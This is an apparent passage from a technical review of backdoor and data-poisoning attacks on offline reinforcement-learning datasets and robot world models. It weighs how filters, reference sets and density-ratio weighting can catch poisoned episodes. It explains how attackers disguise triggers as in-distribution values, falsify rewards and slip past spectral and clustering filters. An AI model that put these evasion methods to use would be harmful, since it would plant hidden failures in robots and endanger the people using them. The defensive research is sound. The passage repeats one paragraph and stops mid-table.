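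The more robust spectral methods, such as whitening, also seem to be untested on backdoored offline policies. They are especially worth testing on the hopper and half-cheetah files, where the standard filter may have detected the robot's stride instead of the trigger.

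## Why poison is hard to tell from ordinary poor behaviour

A mixed-quality dataset contains many strange records that nobody tampered with, such as falls, failed attempts and the erratic actions of policies early in training. Deleting the episodes with the lowest rewards would remove bad behaviour whether or not an attacker put it there, but it can discard a lot of useful data and fails if the attacker has also changed the rewards.

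### True low rewards and false high ones

An attacker might plant episodes in which a robot arm drops a cup whenever a red sticker is in view. The poison is truthful if the episodes are recorded with the low rewards that dropping a cup earns, and falsified if they are recorded with high rewards, as in BAFFLE.

A dataset might contain 50 poisoned episodes, 400 honest but poor ones and 550 good ones. If the poisoned episodes are recorded truthfully and score as badly as the other poor ones, deleting the worst 450 removes all the poison, but the buyer also loses 400 honest episodes, and the precision is 50/450, or 11%. Deleting fewer doesn't improve the precision if the poisoned episodes are spread evenly among the poor ones. The worst 225 would include about 25 poisoned episodes, which is still 11%.

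Now suppose the attacker has falsified the rewards so that the poisoned episodes rank among the best. The 450 lowest-ranked episodes are then the 400 poor ones and 50 good ones. The filter removes no poisoned episodes, and the poisoning rate rises from 5% to 9%.

Scattered reward edits hardly change an episode's return. Raising the reward of 100 steps from 3.0 to 3.5 adds 50 to a return of about 3,000, or less than 2%. If the edits are concentrated so that every step in an episode earns BAFFLE's 75th-percentile reward, the episode could have a higher return than most clean episodes of the same length, because clean episodes usually mix high and low rewards. But a buyer who deleted the highest-return episodes to catch it would also delete the expert data.

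An attacker can also attach false low rewards to good behaviour. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes an attack without a trigger that makes good policies look bad and bad ones look good. The attack limits both the largest change to any one reward and the total change, since extreme rewards would look suspicious. A filter that removes low-return episodes would tend to delete the good episodes from such a dataset and keep the bad ones.

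### Poison in successful episodes

Attackers can have reason to use good episodes even if they don't change the rewards. TrojanTO, the attack on Decision Transformers by Dai and colleagues, fine-tunes a trained model on 10 trajectories, with the trigger and a chosen action inserted at single steps. A model trained on so few trajectories can copy their faults, and poor performance might alert its owner. The attack therefore uses only trajectories above a minimum length, on the assumption that longer episodes are more successful.

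Dai and colleagues compared this choice with random trajectories and with the shortest ones. Their score is the harmonic mean of the attack's success rate and the share of normal performance the model keeps.

| Trajectories used | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Long | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The choice makes no difference on half-cheetah, probably because all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so length can't separate good episodes from bad ones. It matters a great deal on hopper, where a short episode usually means the hopper fell early.

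A high return does not show that an episode is clean, because TrojanTO does not change the recorded returns-to-go. A filter that ranks episodes by return would give an edited trajectory the same rank as the original, near the top of the dataset.

A buyer filtering a dataset would not encounter these trajectories, because the attacker tampers with the model after training. Someone poisoning a large dataset also has less reason to choose good episodes, since 10 bad ones among thousands would barely affect normal performance. They have more reason to do so in a dataset of 50 demonstrations.

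### Whether truthful poison works

Poisoned data with accurate rewards is arguably harmless to a value-based learner, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action. Such an algorithm would correctly learn that an action is bad from a record that pairs the action with its true low reward. If this argument holds, a buyer who uses a value-based learner could keep the poorly rewarded episodes and worry only about false rewards.

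Xu and colleagues make an assumption that supports this argument. They assume that an efficient offline algorithm learns a policy whose true performance satisfies

performance ≥ best performance among policies the data supports − δ

where δ is small. Adding truthful records of bad behaviour does not make the best supported policy any worse, so the learner should still find something close to it.

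When designing BAFFLE, Gong and colleagues also considered simply adding the trigger to ordinary experience and replacing high rewards with low ones. They rejected this approach because it only makes the policy less likely to take the recorded actions when the trigger appears, and does not necessarily make it choose a bad action.

However, the inequality uses average performance in normal use, when no trigger appears. A policy can satisfy it and still fail every time the attacker presents the trigger. Whether this happens depends on the training algorithm.

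Behavioural cloning copies the bad action because it ignores rewards. BAFFLE's results for cloning therefore also apply to poison with truthful rewards, since the algorithm would have learned the same policy from the same states and actions. A 20-step trigger reduced performance by 36% to 86% in the four tasks.

Decision Transformers also learn to reproduce recorded actions, although they consider the return-to-go. When Dai and colleagues varied the reward for individual steps with the attacker's chosen action, neither the attack's success nor normal performance changed much. But if a whole poisoned episode had a low return, the model might learn to take that action only when the user asks for a low return.

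**Implicit Q-learning** gives each recorded action a weight of

weight = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the action, V(s) is the value of the better actions recorded in that state, and β controls how strongly the policy favours good actions. Suppose a good action is worth 100, the attacker's action is worth 20 and β is 0.1. If the network treats a triggered state like similar states without the trigger, V is about 100. The bad action then gets a weight of exp(−8), or 0.0003, and the policy practically ignores it.

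But the network may learn to assign triggered states a different value. If the bad action is the only one recorded in those states, V also falls to 20, and the weight becomes exp(0), or 1. The policy then copies the bad action as readily as it copies a typical action elsewhere. True low rewards can make this more likely because they make the trigger a good predictor of low returns.

Conservative Q-learning lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions relative to recorded ones. In the same example, the good action starts with an advantage of 80, so the algorithm still ranks it higher only if the penalty is smaller than that.

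*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) provides evidence that recorded behaviour can matter more than rewards. On many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms learned safe policies that performed well even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. Li attributes this to the algorithms' pessimism about anything outside the data, which gives the policy an incentive to stay within it. This incentive gives some protection against false rewards when the recorded behaviour is good, but not in triggered states, where the attacker supplied the behaviour.

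No one appears to have published a test of whether a backdoor works against a value-based learner when the poisoned trajectories have their true rewards, so a buyer can't assume that true low rewards make poison harmless.

### What poor episodes are worth

Losing 400 poor episodes often makes little difference to behavioural cloning. It can matter for value-based learners, because they can combine parts of several episodes, and even a failed episode may contain a useful part.

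*Digi-Q* (2025), a study of agents that control devices, describes one recorded attempt that completed the task with many unnecessary actions and another that was direct but failed. The trained policy combined the two into a short, successful attempt, which imitation alone could not have produced. A filter that deleted failures would have removed the direct attempt.

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, provide broader evidence from 16 simulated walking robots. For each robot, they compared a million steps from a fully trained policy with a dataset of the same size in which 70% of the steps came from early training and 30% from late training. Training on one robot's data at a time with IQL had mixed results:

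- Three robots scored 8 to 13 points higher with the mostly poor data.
- Six scored within two points of their result with expert data.
- Seven lost at least 37 points, and three of these barely learned to walk.

Nine of the 16 did about as well or better with only 300,000 good steps. This does not prove that the 700,000 poor steps helped, because Abe and colleagues did not train on the good steps alone, which is what a perfect filter for low-quality data would leave.

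When one policy was trained on all 16 robots, IQL and behaviour cloning performed almost equally well on expert data. IQL scored 5 to 9 points higher on three of the four mixed-quality datasets and about 3 points lower on the fourth. Poor data therefore seems more useful to a learner that uses rewards, though not always.

The strongest result in favour of training on poor data comes from factory scheduling. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a conservative algorithm to assign jobs to machines, then measured how much longer its schedules took than the best known ones.

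| Training data | Excess time of the source method | Excess time of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scheduling rules | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Random choices | 28.2% | 10.7% |

Training on random schedules gave the best policy, even though they were the worst examples to copy. Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute this to coverage, the number of different state-action pairs in the data. Coverage had a correlation of −0.95 with excess time, while schedule quality was almost uncorrelated with it. Poor choices give the learner evidence about which actions are bad, but it can only guess about actions missing from the data.

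This result may not apply to walking robots, because in scheduling every reward measures progress towards the real goal and every episode has the same length. When van Remmerden and colleagues ended episodes early at random, the policy trained on random data became the worst, with an excess time of 39%, compared with 27% for simple rules. Episodes for walking robots can also end early, such as when a hopper falls. The result also depends on the algorithm, since IQL did worst on the random data even under normal conditions.

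Poor data can help one part of training and harm another. *GR-RL* (2025) trains a robot on delicate tasks such as lacing a shoe, where even experienced operators hesitate and make mistakes. People mark each moment when an operator retries, and the episode up to that moment becomes an example of failure. A critic learns to estimate progress from the successes and failures. If its estimate drops sharply after a step, the method excludes that step from the data used to train the policy. Deleting the failures first would have left the critic with less evidence for recognising mistakes.

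Zhou and colleagues' analysis explains why losing rare behaviour can be especially costly. Zhou and colleagues compare how often a desired policy takes an action in a given state with how often that pair appears in the data:

C = largest value of (frequency under the policy / frequency in the data)

The upper limit on the error in the value estimates grows in proportion to C, and for a sequence of l steps it can grow as C^l. If a filter removes half the records of the least well-covered action, such as recovering from a stumble, and changes little else, C doubles and the limit for a five-step sequence can grow by a factor of 32. The actual error may be much smaller, but a buyer can't assume that rare records are safe to discard.

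### Base rates

A better detector would avoid flagging most of the poor but clean episodes, but even a good one produces many false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of clean episodes. If 1% of a dataset of 1,000 episodes is poisoned, the detector flags nine of the 10 poisoned episodes and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so its precision is about 15%.

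In general, if r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and p the poisoning rate,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The next table gives the precision with a recall of 90%.

| Poisoning rate | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

A detector that performs well at BAFFLE's 10% poisoning rate can be unreliable at 1%, even if its error rates on clean and poisoned records stay the same.

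The false-alarm rate also depends on the quality of the clean data. Suppose a detector flags 2% of good clean episodes and 30% of poor clean ones. A researcher who tests it on expert data will report a false-alarm rate of 2%. In a dataset with 10 poisoned, 400 poor and 590 good episodes, it will flag about 132 clean ones, and its precision will be 6%.

An alarm with low precision is still useful because it reduces the number of episodes to inspect, from 1,000 to 59 in the first example. A second detector could narrow the list further. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, both would flag about eight poisoned and two or three clean episodes, for a precision of 77%.

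In mixed-quality data, the detectors' mistakes are probably related, because an episode in which a robot staggers and falls may combine unusual states and activations with large prediction errors. If the second detector also flagged 60% of the first one's false alarms, about 30 clean episodes would remain on the list, and the precision would be 21%.

### Skill levels and gait phases

Honest data also forms distinct groups, which is a further problem for activation-based filters. *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* (2024) separated datasets recorded by several policies into one group per policy, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.987, where 1 is a perfect match with the true groups and 0 is the score expected by chance. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also starts from the observation that offline datasets often come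 from a mixture of distinct policies.

Activation clustering can mistake a small group of clean episodes for poison. Suppose a dataset has 700 episodes from a mediocre policy, 200 from an expert and 100 poisoned episodes that resemble the mediocre ones. If k-means separates the expert episodes from everything else, their cluster holds 20% of the dataset, and the usual rule flags it because it is below 35%. The filter then deletes all the expert data, catches no poison and raises the poisoning rate from 10% to 12.5%.

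Spectral signatures can make a similar mistake. If half the records come from each of two skill levels, and the average activations of the two groups are a distance D apart, the difference in skill adds a variance of

0.5 × 0.5 × D² = 0.25D²

If half the records in a dataset come from a mediocre policy and half from an expert one, and their average activations are a distance D apart, this difference adds 0.25D² to the variance of the activations. Poisoning 10% of the records adds 0.09d², where d is the distance between the average activations of poisoned and clean records. If the two differences lie in unrelated directions and other variation is equal in all directions, the poison determines the direction of greatest variance only when d is more than 1.7 times D. At a 1% poisoning rate, d has to be more than five times D.

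A filter can also mistake normal behaviour for poison within a single skill level, because different phases of a stride need different torques. If a hopping robot spends 30% of its time in the air, k-means might put the airborne steps in one cluster, and the 35% rule would delete them. The remaining data would contain no examples of preparing to land. No published work appears to measure how often this happens.

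More clusters would help separate skill levels and phases, and the poison might end up in a cluster of its own, but the defender would still have to identify that cluster. BAFFLE's harmful actions come from one deliberately bad policy, and a clean dataset could contain an equally bad policy from early in training. Clustering is more useful here for organising an inspection, since a person can watch a few episodes from each of 10 clusters much faster than 1,000 episodes.

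### The identifiability limit

Some poison cannot be identified from the data alone. If an honest but unskilled contributor would produce the same records just as often as an attacker, no test of those records can tell the two apart.

The limit can be stated precisely. For any test,

recall − false-alarm rate on honest poor records ≤ total variation distance

The total variation distance measures how much the distribution of poisoned episodes differs from that of honest poor ones. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If it is 0, a test that flags 90% of the poisoned episodes also flags 90% of the honest poor ones. In the file with 50 poisoned and 400 honest poor episodes, such a test would flag 45 poisoned episodes and 360 honest ones. Its precision would be 11%, the same as if it flagged all 450.

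Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make the same point about images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They added hats to pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to label other pictures "cat" if they contained a hat. Each altered picture was plausible, since a cat can wear a hat. They also found a backdoor in unaltered data, where adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else could make a classifier label it "tennis ball".

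Robot data can contain natural backdoors too. Suppose a tired hobbyist records clumsy episodes with a robot arm in the evening, when a lamp is reflected in the table. A policy trained on these episodes may move the arm clumsily whenever a reflection appears. An attacker could produce the same episodes deliberately. Pooled hobby datasets are likely to contain many such coincidences because each contributor has a particular room, camera and level of skill.

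Poison is hardest to tell from ordinary poor behaviour when the attacker actually performs the bad actions and records them truthfully. BAFFLE's poison is easier to distinguish in principle, because it gives harmful actions high rewards, which an honest recording would not do. A buyer who knows the reward rule can check for this using reward residuals, the differences between the recorded rewards and those the rule gives. If the rewards are human ratings, however, a careless rater could have made the same mistake. Demonstrations without rewards cannot be checked this way.

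Any filter therefore has to make some assumption about the attack or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records separate in a network's activations | The attacker designs poison that does not separate |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The attacker uses a natural-looking object, such as a hat |
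| Poison does not improve accuracy on clean data | The attacker uses plausible examples with correct labels |
| Many clean examples support every feature the model needs | Some important features are rare |

The last assumption is especially doubtful for a mixed-quality dataset, where recoveries and expert actions may be rare.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. To illustrate this, they put a red square in 1% of a set of small images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Training that many offline policies at 3.9 hours each, the time IQL took in the ADG experiments, would take about 45 years on one GPU, so a defender would need an approximation that takes less compute,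 such as the one from Khaddaj and colleagues.

A natural feature that is stronger than the planted one would also make a more effective trigger, and a buyer can reasonably think of the lamp's reflection this way. A policy that drops cups when a reflection appears is unsafe whether or not anyone intended it, so the buyer has reason to remove or correct those episodes without deciding who was at fault. The contributor's honesty still matters for deciding whether to trust the rest of their data, but judging it requires evidence from outside the file, such as a reference set or records of how the data was collected.

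## Triggers that match the data distribution

An attacker can hide a trigger by building it from values that also occur in clean data. Ashcraft and Karra (2021) named these "in-distribution triggers" in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that the environment can produce. In their example from Breakout, a video game in which a bouncing ball knocks tiles out of a wall, the trigger could be one particular combination of the ball's position, speed and direction.

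These triggers are also easier to use. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley et al., 2025) points out that an attacker who needs an impossible observation has to tamper with the signal between the sensor and the policy. If the observation is possible, the attacker only has to arrange objects where the robot will see them.

### Three degrees of matching

A trigger can match clean data to three degrees, each stricter than the last:

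1. Each feature's value is common. The trigger then passes range checks.
2. The combination of features is common. The trigger then also passes checks that compare features within one record, such as Mahalanobis distance.
3. The whole sequence could have occurred. The states before and after the trigger fit too, so a window of several steps shows nothing odd.

BAFFLE's median velocities match the data distribution to the first degree. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the three medians often occur together, or whether they occur in the postures where the attack inserts them. A swinging leg moves slowly at the ends of its swing and quickly in the middle, so a median velocity near zero would be out of place in mid-swing. The trigger also usually breaks the sequence, because the velocities jump to their medians for one step and then jump back.

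CS-GBA, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, deliberately breaks the correlations between state features. It picks a feature that is strongly correlated with others, sets it to its 95th percentile, and leaves the other features unchanged. The altered value is valid on its own but doesn't fit the rest of the state.

Ashcraft and Karra built a trigger that can match the data distribution. In their grid game, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. A line of lava crosses the grid, and three more lava squares lie elsewhere. The trigger is a layout in which the extra squares form a cross or a T with the line. The ordinary game can produce this layout, and the agent's movements follow the game's rules. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 with it.

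Some triggers are harder to classify. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a single missing tile in the Breakout wall as a trigger. The image looks like a normal stage of the game, but they note that the game's mechanics make this particular gap practically impossible. They call the trigger in-distribution, although it would not meet Ashcraft and Karra's definition.

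Ashcraft and colleagues faced a similar question with a simulated robot car. Their trigger is two wandering blocks that keep fixed positions on either side of the car as it drives. The blocks could be in those positions at any one moment, but they would almost never stay there by chance. Ashcraft and colleagues concede that the sequence is almost certainly out of distribution, but respond that their policies see only one observation at a time. This argument does not apply to a filter, which can examine the whole episode.

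| Trigger | Single values | Combination | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE's median velocities | Common | Untested | Usually broken |
| CS-GBA's 95th-percentile value | Valid but uncommon | Broken on purpose | Usually broken |
| Missing Breakout tile | Common | Looks ordinary | Practically impossible |
| Blocks beside the car | Common | Possible | Almost never occurs |
| Lava cross | Common | Possible | Possible |

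Even the lava cross matches the data distribution only in what the agent observes. A recorded episode would still show the agent walking into lava, and if the dataset listed a positive reward for that step, anyone who knew the game's rules could see that the reward was false.

### What a broken correlation reveals

Return to the two joint speeds with a correlation of 0.9, measured in standard deviations from their means. An attacker sets the first to its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 under a normal distribution, in a record where the second happens to be 0. Both values pass a range check easily. For two features with correlation ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

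D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

At (1.645, 0), D² is 2.706/0.19, or 14.2. Under a normal distribution, only about one in 1,200 clean records would lie at least that far out. If both speeds were 1.645, D² would be only 2.8, which about 24% of clean records would reach. A record that breaks the correlation therefore evades checks on single features, but a joint check can catch it.

A joint check misses some altered records, because the second speed is sometimes already high enough to fit the new value. If the attacker picks records at random, a threshold that flags 1% of clean records catches about 65% of the altered ones. At a 5% poisoning rate, about 77% of the flagged records would be poisoned.

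Those figures apply when the defender knows the clean mean and covariance. In a suspect file, the altered records weaken the measured correlation. With 5% of records altered, D² at (1.645, 0) falls from 14.2 to 7.0, and the check catches about half of the altered records at the same false-alarm rate. With 10% altered, D² falls to 4.5.

Real robot data is more complicated than this example. Zhao and colleagues do not report how strongly their chosen features are correlated, and walking data follows curved cycles that a single correlation describes poorly. A nearest-neighbour check or a dynamics model might do better. However, a check across all 17 of Walker2d's sensor values can use many more correlations than a check across two.

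### When a valid value occurs too often

Zhao and colleagues' trigger preserves each feature's range but changes its distribution, although they describe it as preserving the distribution. In clean data, about 1% of records have a value between the 94.5th and 95.5th percentiles. After an attacker sets the feature to its 95th-percentile value in 5% of records, that band holds about 6%. A range check would miss this, but a histogram could show it as a narrow spike. Counting exact repeats could also expose it, as with BAFFLE's constants.

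The same applies to triggers that match the data distribution much more closely. Ashcraft and colleagues tested a maze game in which each wall square has one of six random colours. One trigger is a particular pattern of nine squares, out of 6⁹ (10,077,696) possible patterns. In 1,000 clean episodes, there is about a 5% chance that any two share the same nine colours. If an attacker put the trigger in 10% of those episodes, 100 of them would have identical colours in those squares.

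Ashcraft and colleagues explain that a trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, because a common one would damage normal performance and might reveal the backdoor before deployment. But the trigger also has to appear often enough in the poisoned data for the policy to learn it. It is therefore more frequent in the poisoned data than in ordinary use, even when every poisoned observation could occur naturally.

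The difference is hard to find because the defender does not know which nine squares to compare, and a robot's state has a very large number of possible combinations of features and ranges. Clean data also contains repetition. A hobbyist may start every episode with the arm in the same position on the same table, which would produce many more matches than a randomly coloured maze does. Repetition is a reason to inspect a group of episodes, but not enough evidence to delete them.

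### Whether these triggers evade filters

There is little direct evidence that triggers that match the data distribution defeat dataset filters. Ashcraft and Karra hypothesized that such triggers would be harder to detect because most detection methods look for anomalies, but they did not test this.

Zhao and colleagues say that CS-GBA evades out-of-distribution detection, by which they mainly mean the conservatism of algorithms such as CQL. Their experiments measured the return of trained policies with and without the trigger. On Walker2d, CS-GBA poisoned 5% of the data and reduced a CQL policy's return from 3,430 to 452 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps. BAFFLE poisoned 10% of the data but reduced the return only to 1,336.

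This shows that the attack is strong against a conservative learner, but not that a filter would miss the poisoned records, because CQL's penalty applies to actions and the trigger alters the state. CQL does not check whether one joint speed is consistent with another. Zhao and colleagues did not run an outlier score, a spectral filter or activation clustering on the poisoned files.

The text describes giving each altered record the maximum reward, while the printed algorithm uses the 75th percentile. This difference would matter a great deal for filtering, because fifty thousand copies of the maximum reward would be conspicuous in a million-step file, especially if they accompanied poor actions.

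*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* has three authors, all of whom also worked on CS-GBA. Its attack has no trigger and simply makes the policy worse. The paper claims in its abstract that the changes to the data evade state-of-the-art statistical and spectral defences, but it contains no detection experiment. Its only table of results gives the returns of Walker2d policies after the attack.

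Their reasoning about stealth is also incomplete. The attack limits the sum of the squared changes over the whole file, then changes each record in proportion to its temporal-difference error. This leaves most records almost untouched, which might help against a test that averages over the file. But the remaining changes are larger, and a filter that scores individual records could find them more easily. For the same sum of squares, changing 1% of the records equally instead of all of them makes each change 10 times as large.

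Vyas and colleagues tested detection, with mixed results. They first tried the defence by Bharti and colleagues, which uses clean observations to estimate a "safe" subspace and removes whatever lies outside it. With 32,768 clean samples, the defence removed a white square from the corner of the Breakout screen and restored the agent's performance. It did not remove the missing-tile trigger, and performance did not recover.

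They then recorded the activations of 64 neurons in a policy for the lava game over 10,000 clean episodes, and took the range between each neuron's 2nd and 98th percentiles as normal. The detector raises an alarm when too many neurons fall outside their normal ranges. It caught 92% of episodes containing the trigger, a cross of lava, and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones, for an F1 of 0.94. A trigger can therefore look normal in the observation but still produce unusual activations, because the network has to react to it.

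That result is encouraging for activation-based filters, but the detector had advantages that a dataset buyer may lack. It monitored a trained policy as it ran, and its normal ranges came from an environment known to be clean. Vyas and colleagues also compared nine versions of the detector at 80 thresholds each, and a defender who has never seen the trigger could not choose the best combination this way. Most versions separated the episodes well, though, so the result does not depend on choosing one particular version.

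The F1 of 0.94 also depends on half the episodes containing the trigger. At those error rates, precision would be about 24% if only 1% of episodes contained it. Filtering may also be harder for walking robots, since the filters Gong and colleagues tried on BAFFLE's hopper and half-cheetah data did no better than chance on average.

### Hiding a trigger can make it harder to learn

A policy has to distinguish the trigger from ordinary states, which becomes harder as the trigger gets closer to them. Suppose, in the example with two joint speeds, that a policy cannot distinguish states that differ by less than 0.25 standard deviations in each speed. About 82 of every 1,000 clean steps would set off a trigger at (0, 0), the median of both speeds, but only about one in 5,000 would set off a trigger at (1.645, 0). The uncommon combination is a more reliable trigger because it almost never occurs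 in clean data, which is also why a joint check can find it.

Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence of this trade-off. They trained CQL policies on files with 5% of the records poisoned with either a median trigger or their own trigger, and kept the rest of the attack the same.

| Task | Normal return, median trigger | Normal return, 95th-percentile trigger | Return with median trigger every 10 steps | Return with 95th-percentile trigger every 10 steps |
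|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 978 | 1,941 | 32 | 33 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,702 | 4,726 | 3,304 | 2,873 |
| Walker2d | 3,195 | 3,430 | 2,741 | 452 |

On the hopper, the median trigger halved the policy's normal return. Zhao and colleagues explain that median values are common, so the policy confuses normal states with triggered ones. A buyer who tested this policy would probably notice that something was wrong, even without finding the backdoor.

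The explanation is plausible, but the hopper result supports it only weakly. The normal return also fell to 997 when they kept the 95th-percentile trigger and changed only how they generated the harmful actions, and to 937 when they raised the poisoning rate to 10%. Neither change makes the trigger more common in clean data, so CQL may instead be unstable on this dataset. When they ran the whole BAFFLE attack, including its median trigger, IQL and BCQ kept almost the same normal return as under CS-GBA. Gong and colleagues' CQL hopper agent also kept a normal return of 3,075 with a median trigger, although they used the better medium-expert data.

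Normal performance fell much less on the other two tasks, by 7% on Walker2d and less than 1% on half-cheetah. Walker2d gives better evidence that the median trigger is harder to learn, since showing it every 10 steps did far less damage than showing CS-GBA's trigger as often. But this advantage depends on how often the triggers appear. At every 20 steps, the returns were 3,021 with the median trigger and 3,166 with CS-GBA's.

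Ashcraft and colleagues observed the confusion more directly. In the maze game, poisoned agents often misbehaved when the trigger was absent, especially when the wall colours resembled it. They reduced the problem by putting near-copies of the trigger, with a few squares in different colours, in half of the clean training environments and training the agent to behave normally there.

Someone poisoning an offline dataset might need to include near-copies of the trigger to teach the policy to respond only to the exact one. This would require more tampering and leave an unusual cluster of similar states in the dataset. A defender who found the cluster could compare the actions in it, and would have good reason to be suspicious if a small change in the observation reversed the agent's behaviour.

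Ashcraft and colleagues also counted how often training succeeded, which they defined as a success rate of at least 95%.

| Environment | Trigger | Poisoned models that learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Lava in a line | Impossible sensor values | 53.8% |
| Lava in random squares | Lava pattern | 13.4% |
| Coloured maze | Wall colours | 67.2% |
| Robot car | Positions of two blocks | 99.6% |

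In the two lava games, which are the closest comparison, the matching trigger was much harder to learn. Every clean model learned the game with random squares, so the task itself was not too hard. But the matching trigger in the robot-car task was easy to learn, perhaps because the blocks stayed in the same positions and gave nearly constant sensor readings. A trigger's difficulty evidently depends on how easily the network can distinguish it, and even a trigger that is possible in the environment can be easy to recognise.

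All of these agents learned online, and the attacker controlled the training, so a failed attempt wasted only computing time. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset can also train test policies on it beforehand, but does not know which algorithm or network the buyer will use. A trigger that agents learn in only 13% of training runs would be a poor choice for that attacker. Buyers still can't assume that attackers will avoid such triggers, because an attacker can publish many datasets and needs only one backdoor to work.

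### When the harm appears only in generated data

An attacker does not need to match the data distribution if the harmful behaviour is not in the supplied file. Rathbun and colleagues describe such an attack on world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change. Developers use these models to generate extra training videos from a few real recordings, or as simulators for policies to practise in.

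In this scenario, a company sells recordings of robots that people operated by remote control. The recordings show safe, competent behaviour, and a policy trained directly on them would also be safe. The seller has altered only the pixels of some video frames. When the buyer feeds those frames to a world model, the model generates dangerous demonstrations or misleading predictions, and the buyer trains the robot on them.

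Rathbun and colleagues tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a world model that generates a video from an opening image and a written instruction. The instructions were harmless, such as putting a toy train in a gift box, but the scene also contained an object that could be dangerous, such as a bomb. They generated 20 videos for each of nine such objects under each condition. The figures below are averages over the objects.

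| Camera position | Dangerous videos, vague instruction | Dangerous videos, specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the world model's training data | 15% | 4% |
| Slightly different | 42% | 26% |

Without the attack, about 1% of the videos were dangerous. The attack works better on scenes that don't match the world model's training data. Such scenes are a poor warning sign for the buyer, however, because generating data for new situations is a main reason to use a world model.

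This part of the work is a proof of concept. The generated videos contained impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere, and Rathbun and colleagues could not turn them into data good enough to train a robot. The attacker also needs full access to the world model's parameters, which is realistic for a public model but less so for a private one. The researchers allowed fairly large changes to the frames, so a check of the original pixels might still detect this version, but they expect later attacks to need smaller changes.

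They planted a complete backdoor through a smaller world model used as a simulator. They altered 5% of the starting images so that, when a trigger object was present, the model's predictions degraded severely unless the policy took the attacker's chosen action. A policy trained in this simulator took that action whenever it saw the trigger in the real environment, and otherwise performed as well as a clean policy. Another world model, r2Dreamer, was more resistant, and attacking it required a modified method and a poisoning rate of 25%.

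Filters based on recorded behaviour cannot detect anything wrong in the supplied recordings, because the states, actions and outcomes are all genuine. A buyer who uses a world model therefore also has to filter the model's output before training the policy on it. The dangerous behaviour is visible at that stage, at least in principle. In many of the successful attacks, the dangerous object changed into the requested one just before the robot picked it up, as when a cheese grater became a steak in one video.

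Automatic review of generated videos is still unreliable. The safety filter supplied with Cosmos missed the attacks and did not even block a direct request to pick up a handgun. For each of nine dangerous objects, Rathbun and colleagues also gave Qwen3-VL, a model that interprets images and video, 10 generated videos in which the robot picked up the object. The model labelled all 10 oil videos correctly but only one of the 10 fork videos, and its average over the nine objects was 67%. A filter that looked for objects changing shape would raise false alarms, since world models make such mistakes without any attack.

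If the world model is a simulator, there may be no generated file to filter, because the policy learns from each prediction as it appears. The buyer would have to check the predictions during training or test the starting images beforehand. One possible test is to have the model predict the results of several actions from each image. An image would be suspicious if only one action led to a coherent prediction. Rathbun and colleagues did not try this, and it would be slow for a large dataset, but it looks for the effect the attack needs to work.

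## Filtering with trusted data and records of origin

A buyer with even a few trajectories known to be clean, such as recordings from the buyer's own robot, can use them as a reference set and compare the suspect file with it. An outlier score fitted to the suspect file can miss a large group of poisoned records because they are common enough to look normal. But a reward value shared by a tenth of the file stands out if it almost never occurs in the reference set.

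### Density-ratio weighting

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use this comparison to give each trajectory a training weight:

1. Train a discriminator, a network whose output d lies between 0 and 1, to tell reference trajectories (label 1) from those in the suspect file (label 0). Show it equal numbers of each.
2. Convert the output for each suspect trajectory to d/(1 − d).
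3. Clip the result, so that no weight is below 0.001 or above 2.
4. Train a policy π on the suspect file by behavioural cloning, multiplying the loss on each trajectory by its weight wᵢ:

   loss = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ −log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The reference set is used only to set the weights, and the policy never trains on it.

The conversion in step 2 works because an ideal discriminator outputs

d = p_ref / (p_ref + p_file)

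where p_ref and p_file are the frequencies of that kind of trajectory in the reference data and the suspect file. Dividing d by 1 − d leaves p_ref/p_file, the density ratio.

In this example, 20% of the dataset is poisoned, and the reference set matches the clean part. The table covers three kinds of trajectory, including clumsy ones, which make up 2% of the clean data and 10% of the poisoned data.

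| Kind of trajectory | Share of reference set | Share of file | d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, only in clean data | 10% | 8% | 0.556 | 1.25 |
| Clumsy, in both | 2% | 3.6% | 0.357 | 0.56 |
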